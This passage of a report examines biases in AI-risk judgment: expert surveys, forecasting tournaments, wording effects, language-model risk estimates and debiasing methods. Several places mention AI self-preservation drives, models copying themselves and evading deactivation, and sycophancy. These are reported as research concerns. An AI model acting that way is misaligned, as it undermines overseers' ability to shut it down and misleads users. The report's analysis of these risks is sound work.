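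Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field describes two clusters of answers that tended to go together. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

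The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Field found that 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think a risk is exaggerated and still worth taking seriously.

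The survey also asked how well people knew the alignment problem and three more specialized ideas from safety research:

- Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.
- Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival.
- Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

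| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of the experts surveyed "had heard of" instrumental convergence. This overstates the gap in their knowledge, because 21 percent is the share who knew the concept at least fairly well. Specialization explains some of the remaining gap. About 41 percent of the same experts had little or no knowledge of Markov random fields, an established idea in machine learning, and safety researchers knew less about machine learning than the other respondents.

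People who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The survey gives only weak support for that explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Some respondents may also have understood the idea without knowing its name, since half expected drives toward self-preservation to emerge, although most knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence".

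Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Respondents read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, and five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, so longer study might still change minds. But the result does not suggest that skeptics are unworried only because they lack information.

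### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to estimate threats to humanity. Participants tried to persuade each other, and the organizers paid for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. The groups disagreed most about AI.

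Few participants changed their minds. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

The specialists were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider existential risk a high priority. Half the specialists dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement suggested that the specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the tournament may exaggerate how worried specialists are in general.

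A tournament normally shows who is right by scoring the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this works poorly for existential risk, because accurate feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. The organizers therefore included many questions that would be resolved sooner, hoping that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust.

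By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions could be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to the results that later occurred on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high school students.

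| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are closely related because better language models raised the scores on all of them, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as independent would put the chance of all four at 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the specialists', which overstates how surprising the results were. The specialists still did better than the superforecasters on every outcome.

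Across all subjects, however, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, differing by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Both groups overestimated climate technology, the specialists by more. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Someone who generally expected technology to change fast would seem accurate about AI but would overestimate carbon capture.

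Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Neither beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. They would be much less useful for predicting an event that breaks with the past.

Short-term accuracy did not settle the argument about extinction. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. With only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, the test could have missed a modest link. So far, though, the tournament has not provided evidence that the superforecasters' good record is a reason to accept their estimate of 1 percent.

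### Two groups that could not convince each other

The institute then ran a follow-up with 22 people whose views were especially far apart. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the result in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.1 percent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely moved closer.

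The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could bring their estimates closer together. On average, they expected the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The skeptics' estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent, if independent evaluators found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation, but the skeptics gave that finding only about a 1 percent chance.

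The two groups' views were closer than their headline figures. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. These outcomes included the loss of half the population as well as extinction, so the estimates are not directly comparable with the risk figures for 2100. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about when the danger will come, so a mistake about the speed of AI progress matters a great deal.

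### Newer forecasts and the pace of AI

Since June 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations and compares them with superforecasters and the public. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

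Mathematics has since provided an early test of the panel's forecasts. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median estimates as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Many of those who gave low figures pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, or argued that the problems required creativity that current AI lacked.

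About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

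The panel's forecasts were for official recognition, which takes longer. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. Mayland, who had read the rule, gave only 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030, twice the median. Some low forecasts for 2030 may therefore reflect the rule rather than doubts about AI, but it does not explain why the median for 2040 was only 60 percent.

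Two public statements from 2025 show how hard it is to choose whom to believe. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and its collaborators were close to solving one of the problems and might need 12 to 18 months. In June, the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. Hassabis had a product to promote, while the president represented the institution that judges the solutions. Hassabis was nevertheless much closer on timing, although a competitor reached a solution first. Mayland had called the credibility of Hassabis's remark the biggest influence on his own forecast.

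In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups on the panel expected AI to have a larger effect on society than they had nine months earlier, and that superforecasters had moved further than experts. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The typical expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

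Experts in that survey predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of one model had already reached 3.1 hours. The forecast was not yet wrong, but models had more than seven months left to exceed it.

In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, with slow progress otherwise, should put the total risk at 3.6 percent. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60 percent raises the total to 6.8 percent. An expert who has underestimated AI progress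 may therefore have underestimated the total risk by their own conditional estimates, even if they judged the danger of a given system correctly.

### How the wording changes the answer

The largest surveys of AI researchers show that small changes to a question can shift the answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. In one version of the survey, researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047. In another version, the question was about every occupation instead of every task, and the forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later.

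The question about extinction had a similar problem. Some researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5 percent. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have had the lower answer. As in the Istanbul experiment on the conjunction fallacy, different people answered each version, and naming a cause made the outcome seem more likely.

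In Grace and colleagues' earlier survey, from 2016, the forecast date for machines that can do every task was 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) asks whether the move to 2047 reflects real progress or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit cannot be the whole explanation, because people who always say "in 25 years" give later dates as time passes, and the surveyed researchers gave an earlier one.

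The form of the answer matters even more for very small probabilities. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect surprised the staff, but expected it to be smaller for specialists, who had mostly formed their views beforehand, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The tournament did not test this, so some of the gap between a 6 percent risk and a very small one may depend on how the question was asked. Karger says researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

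Even a well-designed survey can mislead people who misunderstand its questions. LEAP's experts predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. These quantities are different because a person who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

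### Asking language models

In November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk put Grace and colleagues' general question about extinction to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each model five times (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

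The models did not reach the 10 percent figure independently, so the narrow range makes the consensus look firmer than it is. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys and may include this question. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or other experts. Developers also adjust how their models answer sensitive questions, and a moderate figure is a safe answer.

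A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r, then n sources provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kauk's data cannot reveal r, because nobody knows the true probability of extinction. But if it were 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent opinions. If the models only repeated an average of what people have written, they would add nothing to the human estimates.

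Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that does not fit simple repetition of published estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive. More capable models might assess the danger better, but their training might also have included more of the literature on AI risk or differed in other ways. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, though their estimates were closer together. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar answers when developers leave the published estimates out of their training data.

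## What reduces these biases

Remedies for cognitive bias (debiasing) differ in what they change. Warnings and training are meant to change how a person thinks. Rewards, reworded questions and fixed procedures change the task, and rules about who makes a decision and who checks it change the organization.

None of the experiments described here tested a decision about an AI system. Many used students, and a few used managers, intelligence analysts or national security officials. The 2022 forecasting tournament comes closest because some of its questions concerned AI progress, but participants predicted events rather than deciding whether to release a model. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend several of these remedies to AI developers and leave most tests on AI decisions to future research.

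### Warnings

Knowing about a bias often does little to prevent it. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested a warning in the drawbridge experiment described earlier. A judge reminded students about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events could have turned out differently. Of the 25 students who heard the warning, 14 found the city negligent, compared with 15 of the 26 who heard the same trial without it. A modest benefit could go undetected in groups this small, but the warning did not bring the students close to the judgment people made before the flood.

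Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the warning failed because students only had to imagine other outcomes. In the earlier studies that reduced hindsight bias, participants had to give reasons why other outcomes might have occurred or list facts that supported them. A court could copy this by having jurors write down the alternatives on the verdict form. Conklin (2022) calls an instruction to jurors a promising remedy in *I Knew It All Along*, so wording and timing may matter too.

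Roy-Stang and Davies report that awareness of anchoring does not prevent it. Warnings may work better against other biases. In a study of operations managers, giving managers a definition and an example of representativeness significantly reduced the errors it causes.

### Calibration training

Training can make people's confidence more realistic, though it rarely makes it accurate. Alpert and Raiffa gave some of their students detailed feedback on ten estimates and urged them to widen their ranges. The share of true values that fell outside the students' ranges dropped from 34 percent to 19 percent, but it should have been only 2 percent.

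Short courses have also helped people who forecast world events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a course of less than an hour in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The course improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with an untrained group. In its simplest form, a Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 10 percent improvement would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18.

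In the largest test of officials, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, despite strong incentives to be accurate, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. This is good evidence that overconfidence affects people who advise governments and that training can reduce it, although the officials were not judging the risks of AI.

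Training that reduces overconfidence can also worsen underconfidence. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course that takes three to four hours. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the populations of cities, and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Before the course, their ranges were too narrow, but they were underconfident about the true-or-false statements. The course improved the ranges but made the underconfidence worse.

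Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. This average overstates how well calibrated they were, because they were still overconfident about ranges and underconfident about the statements, and the two errors canceled out. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught people to be less confident rather than to recognize what they knew. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

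Calibration learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found modest benefits on several related tasks and none on two others. An AI company that trains its staff on trivia questions should check whether their forecasts about models improve. Before the training, it should find out whether they are overconfident or underconfident, because training that lowers confidence could make an underconfident safety team slower to report a real danger.

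### Rewards and discussion

People make some errors less often when they have a reason to think harder or can talk the problem over with others. In their replication of the Linda problem, Charness and colleagues had 361 students answer alone or after discussing it in pairs or groups of three. Some could earn $4 for the right answer, while others got $2 whatever they answered. The table shows the percentage who made the conjunction error.

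| How students answered | No reward for accuracy | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.1 | 33.0 |
| After discussion in pairs | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| After discussion in threes | 25.6 | 10.4 |

Roy-Stang and Davies report error rates after discussion of 34 percent for pairs and 17.2 percent for groups of three. Those figures combine results with and without a reward, so they partly reflect the reward. Discussion alone reduced errors only moderately in pairs, but by more than half in groups of three.

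If students who saw the right answer always convinced their partners, a group would fail only when all its members would have failed alone. Without a reward, that would happen in 34 percent of pairs (0.581²) and 20 percent of groups of three (0.581³). The actual error rates were higher, so students who saw the answer did not always persuade their partners.

When Charness and colleagues deleted the word "single" from the description of Linda, the error rate among unpaid students working alone fell from 58 to 36 percent, almost as large a drop as paying students produced.

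These students saw both statements about Linda side by side. In the blog discussion *Incentives, Allies Cut Bias*, one critic objects that real decisions seldom offer such a comparison. When people see just the detailed scenario, discussion might help only if a colleague thinks to ask how likely the outcome is without the details.

Group discussion probably reduces bias most when people can easily recognize the right answer once someone explains it. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues studied foreign policy decisions and found that groups were about as biased as individuals. Rewards don't always reduce bias either. Kamin and Rachlinski cite research in which paying people did not reduce hindsight bias. A company could still reward accurate forecasts of the next model's test results.

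### Better ways to make an estimate

Changing the decision procedure helps even people who cannot notice their own bias. Suppose a team has to estimate how many serious security incidents a new model will cause in its first year. Common advice for avoiding anchoring is to set the lowest and highest plausible numbers before making a best guess.

The evidence for that order is mixed. In a 1975 experiment by Selvidge, 16 percent of true values fell outside people's 98 percent ranges when people gave the extremes first, compared with 8 percent when they gave the middle values first. Asking for probabilities instead of bounds, as in the experiment with 24 quantities described earlier, seems to matter more. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found that 34 percent of true values fell outside the range when people named the bounds, compared with about 5 percent when the researchers named the values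 and people gave a probability for each. The team's leader could therefore ask, "How likely are more than 10 incidents? More than 50? More than 200?"

The course that Kelly and Mandel tested teaches a different routine:

1. Start with an extremely wide range and narrow it.
2. Compare it with a bet. Imagine winning $1,000 if the true number falls inside the range, or spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with 90 percent probability. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90 percent sure and should widen the range.
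3. Assume that the range turned out to be wrong, and explain why. This is a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein.
4. Adjust the range, using feedback from earlier estimates.

Kelly and Mandel tested the whole course, so we cannot tell from their results how much each step contributes. In a premortem for the security estimate, each team member might imagine that the model caused 500 incidents and write down what happened. This could bring up a danger nobody had wanted to mention. But Kelly and Mandel point out that looking only for reasons to doubt an estimate may lower the confidence of people who were already too cautious. To balance this, the team could also explain how there might have been no incidents.

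Considering the opposite is a broader version of the same idea, in which people write down reasons why their preferred answer could be wrong. Roy-Stang and Davies describe an experiment by Adame in which training people to list reasons why an anchor was irrelevant reduced its influence. But Kelly and Mandel note that there has been little evidence to support methods that encourage people to consider alternatives to their best guess.

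Written records help teams judge past decisions. Before a release, a team can write down its forecast, its reasons and the options it rejected. It can then reread them after the release, before judging what went wrong. Roy-Stang and Davies cite laboratory research in which giving people a list of their own earlier reasons significantly reduced hindsight bias. The team can also use these records to check its calibration over time. If it makes 20 forecasts at 90 percent, about 18 should come true. If only 13 do, the team has been too confident.

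### Forecasting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting predicts how a project will go from the results of similar past projects, instead of from a story about how it will unfold. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases, called the reference class, and finds the spread of results within it, including how often a given result occurred (the base rate). The forecaster then estimates where the new case falls in that spread.

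Suppose an AI company plans six weeks of safety testing for a new model. Its last ten rounds of testing took the following multiples of the planned time:

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0 and 3.0.

The median is 1.5, so the company should expect the tests to take nine weeks. Nine of the ten rounds took no more than twice the planned time, so allowing twelve weeks would give roughly a 90 percent chance of finishing. A manager who believes that this round will go faster has to explain what makes it different from the other ten. Students in Buehler and colleagues' study similarly became less optimistic when they had to connect their past experience with a new deadline.

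The method works less well when the new case differs from every past one. For instance, some of the low forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems relied on the rate at which people had solved them, one in 25 years. That rate implies about an 8 percent chance of a solution in any two-year period (1 − 0.96²), yet two solutions followed in autumn 2026. The rate was a poor guide because it came from years when mathematicians worked without capable AI. The recent rise in AI's scores on hard mathematics tests would have been a better reference class.

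Estimates of extinction risk depend largely on the choice of reference class. No past invention has wiped out humanity, but many encounters between humans and less capable species ended badly for the other species. An optimist can choose the first class and a pessimist the second, though neither contains a case much like the creation of a superhuman AI system. Using reference classes still helps expose the comparison each side relies on, but it cannot provide a trustworthy probability.

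### Combining forecasts

Taking the median of many forecasts is easy and well supported by evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 16th among 100 forecasters. The median may also have slightly outperformed a formula that predicted no change, but not one that extended current trends.

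The median works because individual errors partly cancel. If five people estimate a risk at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 50 percent, the median is 4 percent, and the person who said 50 has no more influence than if they had said 7. The median cannot correct an error that most of the group shares. Most participants in the tournament underestimated progress in AI, so combining their forecasts did not remove that mistake. Writing estimates down before discussing them also helps people avoid anchoring.

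### Commitments and named responsibility

Organizations can guard against motivated reasoning by deciding what a result will mean before they see it. A company might announce that it will not release a model without stronger security if the model passes more than 20 percent of tests of its ability to copy itself to another computer. If the model then passes 23 percent, managers who want to release it without the added security must openly break or change the rule. Without the rule, they could decide that 23 percent was not very worrying.

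AI companies' safety frameworks can help reduce these biases because they link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company promises to use. How well a framework restrains a company depends on how precise its thresholds are and how easily the company can change them. A phrase such as "significantly increases the risk" leaves the interpretation to people under pressure to release a model. Precision doesn't help if managers can raise a 20 percent threshold to 25 percent after seeing the result.

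Companies sometimes need to change a threshold, for example when a test turns out to measure the wrong ability. They could publish the old and new versions with their reasons for the change, and apply the new one only to models they have not yet tested. OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its Astra model in August 2026 shows that a company will sometimes act on a worrying result, but not whether a commitment made in advance caused the delay.

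Naming one person who must approve or stop a release addresses the diffusion of responsibility. Like the people who thought only they could hear the seizure, a named safety officer might find it harder to assume that someone else will act. But the officer needs the authority to stop a release and protection from dismissal for using it. The case for named responsibility and advance commitments in AI companies is inferred from research on other groups and tasks, which is weaker evidence than a trial in such a company would be.

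### Outside auditors

A reviewer who gains nothing from a release has less reason to excuse a bad result. In December 2026, six companies agreed with the White House's AI task force to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each must also form an internal team to monitor its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

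The agreement is easy to break. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding, and Faisal writes that companies face no penalty for missing the auditor deadline.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a stake in the result, because the auditor could lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. The auditor's approval would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a neutral tester's.

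A government could make auditors more independent by choosing them itself or by paying them from a common fund. Auditors also need access to the model and freedom to design their own tests, since repeating the company's tests would miss the same problems the company missed. They should write down their own estimate of the risk before reading the company's, to avoid anchoring on it.

### AI models as aids to judgment

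Using an AI model to find reference classes, argue the opposite side or track forecasts could make several of these procedures easier. Roy-Stang and Davies cite an experiment by Echterhoff and colleagues in which an algorithm reduced anchoring when people made a series of decisions. But language models are trained on human writing and may repeat human errors.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, gave 45 language models everyday problems designed to reveal eight biases. Depending on the model, 17.8 to 57.3 percent of answers fitted a bias. Larger models tended to give fewer of these answers. Adding detail to the question reduced most biases but made models more likely to blame a person's behavior on character.

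Some of those answers may not be errors. In one example, the choice is between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues count the safe choice as biased, although a cautious person could reasonably prefer it. In another example, a model counts as biased if it guesses that the person in a dress shirt, rather than the one in overalls, is the therapist, even though clothing is evidence about someone's job.

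Warning a model about bias has mixed results, as it does with people. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on problems with and without a feature that triggers a bias. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. Instructions to avoid bias greatly reduced this tendency but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on judgment problems, which included anchoring and sunk costs.

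Huang and colleagues also altered the models' internal computations directly, which reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. In one model, the changes that corrected judgment biases lowered scores on some other tests by up to 19 percentage points. Both studies used models much weaker than today's best, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. The studies also tested models working alone, but an assistant's value depends on whether people judge better with it than without it.

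Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is a particular danger for someone who wants reassurance. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that it arises when developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. An engineer who asks, "Our monitor caught every attack, so the model is safe to release, isn't it?" may get agreement and mistake it for independent support. The engineer could instead give the model the test results without revealing a preference and ask for the strongest case for and against release.

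The order of the options also affects the models' answers. When the three models had to choose between two items, 30 to 66 percent of their choices depended on which item came first. A user can check for this by asking again with the order reversed. If the recommendation changes, the user should disregard it and examine the reasons on each side.
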